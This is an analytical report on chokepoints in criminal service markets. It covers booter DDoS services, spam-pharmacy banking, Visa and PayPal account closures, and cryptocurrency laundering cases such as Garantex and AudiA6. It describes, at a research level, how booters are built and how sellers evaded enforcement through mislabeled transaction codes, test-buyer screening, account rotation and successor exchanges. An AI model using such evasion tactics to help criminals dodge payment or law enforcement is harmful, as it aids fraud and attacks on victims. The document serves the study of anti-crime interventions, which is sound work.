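# Chokepoints in crime-as-a-service markets and what they imply for AI-enabled misuse

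## What is a chokepoint in a criminal service market, and how is its effect measured?

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, infrastructure or labor to customers who lack the skill to build them. Common products include attacks that knock websites offline, fake login pages that steal passwords, and ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. For about fifteen years, banks, technology companies and police have tried to damage these businesses by denying them something they need, such as card payments or web hosting. Such an input is a chokepoint if many criminal services share it, few suppliers provide it, and replacing it is slow or expensive. AI models are now among these inputs, which raises the question of whether lessons from the earlier efforts apply to them.

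### Who does what

In the early 2000s, a single spammer might have sent the email, designed and hosted the shop, taken the payments and answered the customers, according to *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of email spam by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. By 2010 separate businesses did most of this. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015), by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, calls the result "a loose federation of specialists", from whom a newcomer can buy dozens of components and assemble a new crime. Outsourcing lowers the barrier to entry, as van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues note in *Plug and Prey?* (2018), but it also makes the newcomer dependent on other people's businesses.

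An operator runs a criminal service. Affiliates are independent criminals who bring in victims or buyers through the service and share the revenue. Operators rely on suppliers, many of which are lawful companies, such as domain registrars and payment firms, that sell to everyone. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes this arrangement in the online trade in counterfeit medicines, where the operator provided the shop software, took the payment and shipped the pills, while the affiliate attracted the customers for about 40% of each sale. Ransomware affiliates get a larger share. Qilin, a dominant ransomware group in 2025, leaves them 80–85% of each ransom, according to Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026*. Operators of such platforms may also supply ransom negotiation, money laundering and a website for leaking stolen data. The large share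 left to affiliates suggests that operators have to compete for capable ones.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes coding as a fairly marginal skill in the cybercrime economy and gives more weight to logistics, administration and enterprise. One person may also fill several of these roles. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an underground fraud community, notes that researchers have rarely checked whether the same users work at several stages of the trade.

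A booter shows how the pieces fit together. Booters, also called stressers, are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until its connection fails. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, examined leaked databases from two of them, scraped the public pages of a third and bought cheap subscriptions to several others. A typical sale went as follows:

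1. The customer sees an advertisement on a forum, or searches for "booter", and opens the website. The site usually sits behind Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, partly because rival booters attack each other.
2. The customer buys a subscription, at that time for $10–$300 a month, through PayPal or in Bitcoin.
3. The customer types the victim's internet address into a web form.
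4. The website passes the order to an attack server, which the operator commonly rents from a hosting company.
5. The attack server sends small requests to misconfigured machines around the internet, with the victim's address forged as the sender.
6. Those machines send their replies, which are much larger than the requests, to the victim.

So even this simple business needs advertising, a domain name, protection from rivals, a way to take money, rented servers and a list of misconfigured machines. Some booters have no attack servers and buy capacity from bigger booters through an automated connection. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) logged traffic to booter sites that police had seized and found that ten sellers accounted for 97% of these automated connections. The many brands a customer can choose from may therefore rely on a few suppliers.

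Over eighteen months, the booter Asylum Stresser took in only about $35,000 from 3,963 subscribers and launched 483,373 attacks, or roughly seven cents of revenue per attack.

### Four properties of a chokepoint

Four properties determine whether an input is worth attacking: how few suppliers it has, what a replacement costs, how long the replacement takes, and whether anyone is able and willing to refuse service. *Click Trajectories* is still the clearest demonstration because it measured several inputs of one criminal trade side by side.

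The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and grouped them by the affiliate program behind each one. They then placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica watches and other luxury goods, and pirated software. For 76 of these orders, they obtained transaction details identifying the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf and is liable for them. Only 13 banks handled these 76 payments. Weighted by spam volume, three of the banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the three were in Azerbaijan, St. Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia.

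The 95% figure assumes that all the sites of one program used the same bank, because the researchers could not buy from every site. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions. The figure also measures share of spam rather than share of sales, so a program that sent little email but sold a great deal would barely affect it.

Selecting targets by concentration alone would have identified the wrong ones as well as the right one. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but it was a poor place to intervene because a new domain costs little. The table compares the targets using figures from Levchenko and colleagues, except for the time to replace a domain, which comes from McCoy and colleagues.

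| Input | Concentration in 2010 | Cost of replacement | Time to replace | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of domains | Under $1 each in bulk | Minutes | About 900 accredited registrars, some indifferent to complaints |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of web servers | From about $30 a month with a host that ignores complaints | On demand | Thousands of hosting companies |
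| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of goods | Setup fees, plus money the old bank may keep | Days or weeks | The seller's bank, the card network or the buyer's bank |

The booter NightmareStresser fits the top row. US authorities seized one of its domains in 2022 and had to seize its domains again in September 2026. By then the service had more than 550,000 users, according to security researchers cited in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). The Justice Department attributes hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022 to the service, in a statement that appears in *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (Alaska Native News, 2026).

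Banks were scarcer, and Levchenko and colleagues had some evidence for this beyond the setup times. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programs stayed with the same bank, and those that moved went almost entirely to banks already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. But three large pharmacy programs moved to it at about the same time, and it was in Azerbaijan, like the one they had left. Closing accounts at a single bank would therefore have achieved less than the 95% suggests, unless somebody was ready to act against the next one too.

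Of a chokepoint's properties, the right to refuse is the easiest to overlook. The three banks had little reason to turn the business away, and the sales may not have been illegal where the banks operated. Levchenko and colleagues instead proposed that customers' banks in the United States decline certain online card payments to a list of acquiring banks. The idea was practical because sellers mostly labeled their transactions honestly. The correct category code appeared on 85% of the pharmacy purchases, probably because Visa fined acquiring banks for false codes. American banks had already blocked some gambling payments in a similar way. A few undercover purchases would be enough to update the list faster than a seller could open a new account.

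All of this was still a forecast, since nobody had closed an account as part of the study, and Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Later evidence on card payments is more encouraging, at least for counterfeit software, where McCoy and colleagues found that a focused effort devastated sales.

He and Loh (2026) argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that the pattern is general because fake accounts and automated scripts get cheaper per unit as a fraud grows, while ways of getting money out do not. Each merchant account or recruited money carrier has to pass its own identity check. They add that the argument weakens where criminals can cash out without such checks, for example through lax cryptocurrency exchanges.

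A supplier's ability to refuse service also depends on how an AI model is released. An API-hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an account or key that the provider can revoke. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can copy, alter and run the model, and no supplier can take back existing copies.

### What one closed account costs

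Levchenko and colleagues define the business impact of an intervention as the cost of the replacement plus the revenue lost while the seller looks for it. For payments it helps to show separately the money that the old supplier keeps:

> loss = cost of replacement + (revenue per day × days without service) + money forfeited

That last term comes from how banks protect themselves. A cardholder can dispute a charge months after the sale, and if the merchant has vanished, the acquiring bank has to pay. Banks that accept risky merchants therefore commonly withhold 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days, as McCoy and colleagues explain.

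If a seller takes $1 million a month in card payments and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days, the bank withholds $100,000 each month. It starts releasing the oldest money in the seventh month, so the balance levels off at $600,000. If the bank closes the account, it can use this balance to cover disputed charges and fines, and the seller may lose all of it after a complaint of criminality. Two weeks without card payments would cost the seller about $467,000 more in sales, but the net loss is smaller because the seller doesn't have to pay affiliates their 40% or buy the goods for those sales.

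If the same seller loses a domain, a new one costs a few dollars. Even if every sale went through the old domain, ten minutes offline would lose the seller about $230 in sales.

The $600,000 at risk would fall to $300,000 with a 90-day holdback, or to $100,000 if the seller had opened the account only a month earlier. The seller's revenue matters even more. Asylum Stresser earned about $2,079 in an average month, so the original terms would have put about $1,250 at risk. Asylum probably couldn't have afforded a dedicated card account anyway, since Karami and colleagues put the capital, fees and possible fines at $25,000–50,000, or one to two years of its revenue. It received almost all of its income through PayPal instead. Whether an input is a chokepoint therefore depends partly on who needs it.

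### Which outcome to count

A study of an intervention can measure at least four outcomes. The easiest to measure is service availability, meaning whether the website loads and whether people visit it. Measuring revenue usually requires a leaked database or visible cryptocurrency payments, and measuring attack volume requires sensors that detect the attacks. The public cares about harm to victims, which is the hardest outcome to observe.

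Web traffic, attack volume and revenue don't always change together. After police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, the replacement sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet Vu and colleagues found that the worldwide volume of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Judged by web traffic alone, the operation would have looked like a lasting success. Some operators also gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption, and during those days a booter keeps launching attacks without earning anything new from those subscribers.

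A count of attacks also does not measure damage. Most of the victims that Karami and colleagues identified were home connections and gaming servers. Half an hour offline annoys a teenager playing a game and could endanger a hospital, but each counts as one attack. If an intervention deterred bored teenagers but not extortionists, the number of attacks would fall a great deal while harm might barely change.

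### Interrupted time series

Suppose the number of attacks drops in the week after a seizure. It might have dropped anyway. An interrupted time series is a statistical method that compares activity after an event with what the earlier trend and the season would predict. In its simplest form:

> attacks in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *s*(*t*) + *d* × *D*(*t*) + error

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the weekly growth, and *s*(*t*) is the usual rise or fall for that time of year. *D*(*t*) equals 1 during the weeks when the intervention may be having an effect and 0 in all others, so *d* is the intervention's effect.

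Suppose attacks start at 1,000 a week and grow by 10 a week. Police seize several booters in week 20, in mid-December, when attacks usually run 100 below trend. The model predicts 1,000 + 200 − 100 = 1,100 attacks. Sensors record 900, so the estimated effect is −200, a fall of 18%. A simple comparison with week 19, which had 1,190 attacks, would overstate the fall as 290. By week 26 the holiday is over and the model predicts 1,260 attacks. If sensors then record 1,250, the effect has almost disappeared. If it had stayed at 200 fewer attacks a week for six weeks, the operation would have prevented about 1,200 attacks.

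Attack counts vary widely, so researchers often fit the model to the logarithm of the expected count, which gives the effect as a percentage. Vu and colleagues did this for the December 2022 seizures. In their data from one network of honeypots, decoys that pose as the misconfigured machines booters exploit, the coefficient was −0.50, or 39% fewer attacks than expected. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 3% to 62%, so it only narrowly excludes zero.

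Seasonality is a serious problem here because police tend to act just before Christmas, when gaming and attacks on gamers increase. The same model, applied to the same honeypots, also estimated a drop of about 37% for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. A second honeypot network showed no significant change that Christmas. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for 2022 as an upper bound on the effect of the seizures. Their attack data cover two years, so they have only one ordinary Christmas to compare with, which is a weak basis for comparison.

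Partial data can mislead in either direction. Honeypots record attacks that bounce off misconfigured machines but miss those sent directly to the victim. Vu and colleagues also used alerts from NETSCOUT, a network security company, which cover only attacks of medium severity or worse and so miss many booter attacks. About three-quarters of booters publish their own attack counts, which they have a motive to inflate. The drop of December 2022 is credible mainly because it appears in all four datasets, which have different flaws.

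**Displacement** is the movement of sellers, customers or attacks to another service after an intervention. A researcher who watches only the closed service will mistake displacement for success. Using the surviving services as a comparison group exaggerates the effect further, because customers who move count twice, as a loss for the closed service and as growth for the others. Police closed Archetyp, a dark web drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. Another market, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Europol takes this as a sign that users migrated. That is plausible, but the number of listings doesn't show how much was sold, and two other large markets had shut down in the meantime. Over longer periods, total activity may hardly change. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), which examines the trade in tools that disguise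 malware, cites an eleven-year study of Hack Forums in which Akyazi found that supply and demand remained stable even after the takedown of major marketplaces.

The effects of **simultaneous events** are hard to separate even with good data. Around the December 2022 seizures, police also arrested suspected operators, Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booter sites to unsettle customers, and search advertisements warned people that such attacks are illegal. The estimated effect is for all these measures combined, and no statistical model can separate their contributions when they happen at about the same time. Researchers also have some freedom in deciding when an effect begins and ends. Vu and colleagues tried different dates and kept those that fitted well, which is common practice but tends to favor finding an effect. An estimate would be stronger evidence if the researchers had fixed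 the dates before they saw the data.

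## What happened when criminal sellers lost card and PayPal payments?

In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues could only predict that spammers would struggle without their banks. Later that year, brand owners began getting the merchant accounts of counterfeit sellers closed, and in 2014 PayPal started freezing the accounts of booters. Researchers followed both efforts as they happened and supplied the reports that prompted the PayPal freezes.

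### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, a card network such as Visa, the acquiring bank, and the merchant. McCoy and colleagues describe the steps of an online purchase:

1. The cardholder enters a card number on the merchant's payment page.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank forwards the request through the card network to the issuing bank. The request identifies the acquiring bank, its country and the merchant's line of business.
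4. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, usually at once.
5. A day or so later, the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank, which pays the merchant.

Sales agents and payment processors often stand between the merchant and the acquiring bank, but the bank must still cover any disputed charges, or chargebacks, that the merchant cannot pay. The bank can remain exposed for 180 days, and a single fraudulent merchant can cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in chargebacks a day, according to *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. The OCC warns that such losses can make a bank fail.

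Risky merchants therefore pay higher processing fees. An ordinary shop may pay under 2% of its sales, while a high-risk seller may pay 10% or more, on top of the money the bank holds back.

Chargebacks give a bank good reason to avoid merchants who cheat their customers. They are much less effective against sellers of counterfeit software, because the customers often know what they are buying and don't complain. Someone other than the customers therefore had to make these sellers' accounts expensive for the bank.

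### Visa's rules and fines

Visa had no legal duty to do this. In 2007 a US appeals court ruled that card networks were not liable for merchants' copyright infringement. Visa's earlier attempt to help had also gone badly. Yee (2011), in *Testimony of Denise Yee, Visa Inc.*, told a US Senate committee about AllofMP3, a Russian music download site that record companies complained about in 2006. Visa took legal advice, and the site's acquiring bank stopped handling its payments. The site sued the bank and won, and a second Russian court then found the site legal in Russia. Visa had to let the bank resume the site's domestic payments.

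Visa nevertheless accepted complaints voluntarily. After a brand owner reported a website, Visa made a test purchase to identify the acquiring bank, which then had five business days to respond. The bank had to either stop the merchant from selling the goods or close its account, unless the merchant could document that its business was legitimate. Few brand owners used the procedure. Visa received only 30 inquiries in the six months before Yee testified in February 2011.

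In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high risk. It also began requiring acquiring banks to have $100 million in equity capital and a good record of managing risk before they could sign new online merchants in high-risk categories. Its rules now named the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeit goods as examples of illegal transactions. Visa greatly increased its fines, which rose with repeated violations, and a bank that still didn't comply could lose the right to offer merchant accounts.

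Visa replaced this program in May 2023. Under the new one, a bank that signs high-risk merchants without the proper registration can be fined up to $100,000 a month, according to G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program*. A bank that charges such merchants 10% of their sales would need $1 million of those sales each month to cover the maximum fine.

Complaints also became easier to file. Brand owners and payment companies had negotiated a faster complaint process with the help of a White House office, and in January 2012 the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade group, opened a shared portal for complaints. IACC's *RogueBlock* page reports a total of more than 5,000 closed merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites. Because the fines rose at about the same time, it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

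### Test purchases from 40 programs

McCoy and colleagues studied the effects of account closures by ordering goods from 40 affiliate programs over about two years. Of these, 25 sold medicines and 15 sold counterfeit software. The researchers attempted 676 orders and completed 429. The banks that issued the researchers' cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank and merchant account behind each sale.

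A seller has little reason to change a working account, so when an account stopped appearing in later purchases, the researchers inferred that something had forced the change. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made against accounts belonging to more than 25 of the programs. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The 429 payments went through 30 acquiring banks. Five handled only one or two purchases, probably as part of failed trials, which leaves about 25 banks for the whole group. That is more than Levchenko and colleagues had found, but still few enough to monitor.

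The table uses the counts of McCoy and colleagues to show what happened after an account disappeared.

| Account that disappeared | Next purchase used the same bank | Next purchase used another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
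| Software, complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly led to sellers losing their bank accounts, but it is less clear whether they put sellers out of business. Pharmacies that lost an account after a complaint were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop taking payments than those that lost one for other reasons. Software sellers showed the opposite pattern, but that comparison covers only 16 accounts, some of which belonged to the same program.

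Even a seller that found a new bank could lose the money its old bank held back, which could in many cases exceed $1 million. The test purchase behind the complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

The researchers paid only with Visa cards and placed few orders between April and August 2011. Some sellers also learned to recognize test buyers, so a refused order didn't always mean the seller had lost its bank.

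### Why software sellers collapsed and pharmacies did not

In early 2011, four banks handled payments for 13 of the software programs. In late November, a large software manufacturer began to complain about all the programs and targeted each new account they opened. The programs spread across eleven other banks, and three of the original four stopped handling their payments. One operator, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that the program was closing while it looked for another bank. A week after the first gloomy posts on a Russian-speaking forum, a participant wrote that all the software programs had closed.

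McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it was all but certain to ruin any new banking relationship. Even a bank that specialized in risky merchants had nothing to gain from a customer that would draw a complaint within weeks.

One of the four original banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, got into trouble in the same weeks for unrelated reasons, so complaints did not cause all of the disruption. But one bank's failure would not explain why the programs kept losing accounts at others. The lack of sales figures for these programs is a more serious limitation. The researchers inferred the collapse from refused orders and from what operators and affiliates wrote.

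The pharmacies faced less systematic complaints. PharmCash, a medium-sized program, had one account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when both drew complaints in November 2011. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after another round of complaints, and moved to two banks in China. Affiliates of other pharmacies reported masses of declined orders, and one wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", but most of the programs kept selling.

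Persistence is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the pharmacy trade was also larger, more profitable and more sophisticated, so it might have survived an equally determined campaign. The study compares only two trades, which is too few to separate these causes.

### How the sellers fought back

A brand owner has to find a merchant account before complaining about it, so many pharmacies tried to keep test buyers out. Over two years, 14 programs phoned the researchers to confirm an order. Others asked for a scan of a driver's license, a credit card or a prescription. Some blocked internet addresses from earlier failed orders. Some blocked cards from particular banks, so the researchers had to find several card issuers to keep buying.

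Screening also drove away real customers. After one program began requiring photo identification from new buyers, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some programs accepted only existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales in earlier data on the trade.

Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so two programs that sold software defended themselves more cheaply by removing the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell everyone else's. Their banks kept the accounts open despite several complaints. Other brand owners could then have complained about their own products, but nobody had organized that. Pharmacies tried something similar by replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, at the risk that customers wouldn't recognize the name.

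Other sellers lied about what they sold. In 2010, most pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code. After Visa singled out those codes, sellers began to label their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by mid-2012 the codes were wrong on nearly 70% of transactions. The false codes undermined the proposal by Levchenko and colleagues that issuing banks decline certain payments, because it relied on accurate codes. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such arrangements were fragile because the false label itself broke the rules, so anyone could report it, and many banks closed the account immediately.

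Hiding the account is still a common defense. *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience of Purchase Scams* (Recorded Future, 2025) describes fraudsters who hide the link between their fake shops and the merchant accounts that collect the money.

### PayPal and the booters

Most booters relied on PayPal, which could freeze a seller's balance itself, so there was no distant bank to persuade.

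In April 2014, Karami and colleagues began monitoring 60 booters with software that started a purchase and read the seller's PayPal identifier from the payment page. The checks cost almost nothing because the software never had to complete a payment. After about six weeks, the researchers started reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them and looked for other booters on its own.

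The analysis covers 23 booters that could take PayPal at least half the time before the reports began. On a typical day in that period, 70–80% of them could take it. The share fell to about 50% within a day or two of the reports starting and later to about 10%, then moved between 10% and 30% until the study ended in late July. The average life of a PayPal account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. Seven of the booters shut down.

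Some of this decline was likely anyway, because a group chosen for its past success tends to do worse afterward. The researchers also left out booters that never used PayPal after the action began, which would hide some of the effect. Neither problem easily explains such a sharp drop within two days of the first reports.

Two booters avoided long outages by frequently changing payment accounts, and one used 22 accounts in about seven weeks. Others sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website so that PayPal couldn't see which booter they had come from. A few made customers open a support ticket to pay, which defeated automated monitoring but annoyed customers who wanted to start an attack immediately.

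Most of the surviving booters also offered Bitcoin. Karami and colleagues concluded that booters lost customers by relying on it. They based this partly on how many booters kept opening PayPal accounts that they could expect to lose. Fewer than 2% of registered users became paying subscribers at Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, compared with 15% at Asylum Stresser, which took PayPal. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Lizard Stresser was in the news at the time and many people may have registered out of curiosity. Lizard Stresser received 225 support tickets, 42 of them from people asking to pay by PayPal.

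### What the vDOS database shows

A leaked database from a larger booter, vDOS, covers July 2014 to July 2016 and gives a better view of revenue and customers. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in that time. PayPal's action began to hurt vDOS in August 2015, about a year after the study of the 23 booters.

KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, reported the monthly figures from this research. Revenue peaked at over $42,000 in the month before the action and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record. Measuring from the peak makes the decline look larger. Average revenue from PayPal and Bitcoin over the five months before August 2015 works out at roughly $37,500, so the decline from that average was about 47%, compared with 52% from the peak.

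In August 2015, PayPal income fell by $12,458 from its earlier average of $28,523, while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half of the loss. Total revenue from the two fell by only about 16%.

vDOS then turned to other companies that process card payments. These and other regulated channels brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 in June 2016, probably because the companies discovered what they were paying for and closed the accounts. By July, Bitcoin was the only source of income left. Much of the damage therefore came after the first month, as vDOS ran out of substitutes for PayPal.

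In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy used the same database to follow individual customers and found that those who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Most of those who relied on PayPal left and did not return. For a teenager who wanted to knock a rival out of a game, getting Bitcoin may have been more trouble than the attack was worth. By 2025, however, booter customers often paid in cryptocurrency, as Vu and colleagues note.

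The operators' loss may also have been smaller than the fall in their revenue. PayPal could freeze money that customers had already paid, so the operators may never have received part of their earlier revenue.

### Did the number of attacks fall?

Monthly attacks recorded in the vDOS database fell from a high of just under 100,000 to just under 60,000 in the last month with attack data. KrebsOnSecurity credits the payment action with helping to cut attacks by at least 40%. The researchers more cautiously described a correlation and warned that their attack records were incomplete and had probably missed the peak. A higher peak would make the fall larger, but comparing the busiest month with the last one tends to exaggerate any decline.

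A bigger problem is displacement, since one booter's database cannot show whether its former customers subscribed to a competitor that still accepted PayPal.

The study of 23 booters can't settle this either, because it measured whether they could accept payment, not how many attacks they launched. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) published evidence that daily attacks fell steeply at Infected Stresser, but that again is a single service. The study of counterfeit goods has the same gap, since McCoy and colleagues tracked merchant accounts but not how much spam people received.

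Estimating the effect on attacks would require an interrupted time series analysis of data from sensors that detect attacks from many booters. Even then, the start date would be hard to define because PayPal closed accounts over many weeks.

### What the successful cases had in common

In both campaigns, somebody kept buying or checking after the first closures. How quickly they had to report a new account depended on how quickly the seller could replace it. As a rough guide:

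> share of time with payments = life of an account / (life of an account + time to replace it)

If a pharmacy's accounts last 30 days each and it needs 14 days to open another, it can take card payments 68% of the time. A booter that needs one day to open a new PayPal account can take payments 76% of the time, even if each account lasts only 3.1 days. To bring the booter down to 50%, PayPal would have to close every account within a day. This calculation leaves out the money lost at each closure, which hurts the pharmacy much more than the booter. Monthly test purchases may therefore be enough against a seller that needs a bank, but a booter on PayPal has to be checked daily.

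Reports do little unless the company receiving them has something to lose by ignoring them. Acquiring banks faced fines, chargebacks and possible expulsion from the card network. PayPal's motives are less well documented. Karami and colleagues say the booters broke PayPal's terms of service but don't say what PayPal would have lost by tolerating them.

A seller should also find it harder to open a second account than a first. Payment processors have to check new merchants against a list of those the card networks have expelled, according to Ferguson and Meador, two commissioners of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The list doesn't catch sellers who hide behind a new company, and Yee complained in 2011 that sellers could often do this. Mastercard (2025) advises acquiring banks to verify who actually owns a merchant as well as check the lists.

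Payment companies also earn fees from bad merchants, so they have a reason to ignore misconduct. The FTC's *Nuvei Complaint* (2026) alleges that the processor Nuvei opened accounts for merchants that other companies had already dropped for cause. The FTC also alleges that the processor BlueSnap kept serving a company called ACRO for over a year while Visa's reports showed that customers were disputing 29–40% of ACRO's charges as fraudulent. American Express asked BlueSnap to close the accounts, but according to the FTC, people at BlueSnap instead advised ACRO's owners on how to open new ones without triggering fraud detection.

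## Do payment chokepoints still work when criminals are paid in cryptocurrency?

A Bitcoin payment goes directly from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. Nobody has to approve the seller, nobody can reverse the payment, and no bank holds back 10% of the seller's revenue. Cryptocurrency therefore removes the acquiring bank, whose refusal badly damaged the trade in counterfeit software.

Most operators still want ordinary money in the end, and several kinds of business stand between them and it:

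- Exchanges trade coins for cash or bank deposits. They hold their customers' coins, so they can freeze them, and many must run know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity.
- Stablecoin issuers sell tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. An issuer such as Tether can freeze the tokens at any address.
- Mixers pool many customers' coins and pay out different ones, which obscures the trail.
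- Escrow markets, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Money launderers advertise there.

Exchanges received 39% of the ransomware money that moved in 2024, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) by Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain tracing. Stablecoins made up 63% of all illicit transactions, although ransomware groups and drug markets still relied mainly on Bitcoin.

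The cash-out trade is also fairly concentrated. Ransomware groups send money to between 600 and 760 services a year, and the top five receive 42–57% of it, according to TRM Labs' *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6* (2026). That is much less concentrated than the market for spam-advertised goods, where three banks served 95% of the goods. The top five's share fell to 42% in 2023, when interventions hit several large services, and was back at 51% in 2025. The trade can stay this concentrated even if the top services keep changing, so if one is removed, another may take its place.

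Chainalysis and TRM Labs both sell tracing, and they benefit when cryptocurrency crime looks large and traceable. They group addresses that seem to have the same owner and attach a name to each group. New names can change the totals a lot. Chainalysis first estimated illicit receipts for 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the estimate to $46.1 billion a year later. Its first estimate for 2024 was $40.9 billion, which looks like a decline only because the 2023 figure already included a year of additions.

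### Garantex

The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Moscow exchange, in April 2022 for handling money from ransomware groups and the drug market Hydra. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Garantex, but its website and most of its business kept running.

Garantex grew after it was sanctioned. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports average inflows of $620.8 million a month in the four months up to the sanctions and $1.3 billion a month from then until October. Chainalysis attributes the growth to most users being in Russia, which doesn't enforce US sanctions. Russia had also invaded Ukraine two months before the sanctions, and Russians were losing access to Western finance, so demand would probably have risen anyway. The figures can't isolate the effect of the sanctions, but they make it hard to argue that the sanctions crippled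 the exchange.

Foreign exchanges that obeyed the sanctions could have refused coins from Garantex if they had recognized its addresses. SecurityWeek reported that, according to US prosecutors, Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day to avoid being recognized.

Almost three years later, on March 6, 2025, the U.S. Secret Service seized three of Garantex's domain names (U.S. Secret Service, 2025). German and Finnish police took its servers, and authorities froze more than $26 million. Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019, so the frozen money equaled about 14 hours of its average volume. US officials had also copied its customer and accounting databases, according to The Record, and these may prove more useful than the money.

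Garantex's managers had prepared for this. TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* describes a successor exchange, Grinex, incorporated in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. In January 2025, Garantex began moving funds into A7A5, a new ruble-pegged token. Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex, which had a near-identical interface. Customers with frozen balances received the same value in A7A5, which they could trade or redeem at Grinex. Garantex's customers therefore had a new exchange almost at once, whereas a pharmacy that lost its bank had to search for another.

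Traders had exchanged more than $9.3 billion in A7A5 on Grinex by late June 2025, according to a social media post that appears in Digital Money Box's *US Treasury Doubles Down, Hits Crypto Exchange Garantex with Second Sanction*. That is roughly $2.5 billion a month, about twice Garantex's inflows in 2022. The comparison is weak, both because the Grinex figure comes from a social media post and because Chainalysis counted coins arriving at Garantex, while the same A7A5 tokens could change hands on Grinex many times. Still, the volume suggests that the seizure had not destroyed the business. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025.

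### Huione Guarantee

The Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group owned Huione Guarantee, an escrow market on Telegram whose vendors sold scam technology and money laundering, among other things. Chainalysis estimated in February 2025 that Huione and its vendors had processed more than $70 billion since 2021, or about $1.4 billion a month. This total covers all transactions, so the criminal portion is smaller by an unknown amount.

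Telegram removed Huione Guarantee's channels in May 2025, and the market announced that it was closing. Its chokepoint was a messaging company rather than anything on a blockchain. An escrow market needs a place where strangers can find vendors and check their reputations, and Telegram could delete that place in a day. But Telegram also hosted rival markets, including Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione had already bought a stake. Many vendors moved there, though it is unclear how much of their trade followed.

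US authorities continued to target the conglomerate's other businesses. In June 2026, they seized a cloud computing account that hosted the systems of several Huione subsidiaries, which allegedly helped move scam proceeds into banks, according to IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026). On the same day, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office proposed extending its rule on the Huione Group to another company, H-Pay Service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A rule that names specific companies has to be extended whenever the business appears under a new name.

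### AudiA6

AudiA6 sold cryptocurrency laundering as a service. Customers contacted it by private message, sent coins to one of its wallets and received "cleaned" coins within about an hour, minus a 3–10% commission, according to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026). To do this, AudiA6 used thousands of exchange accounts it had opened with stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to such accounts. The service therefore depended on lawful exchanges that failed to spot false customers.

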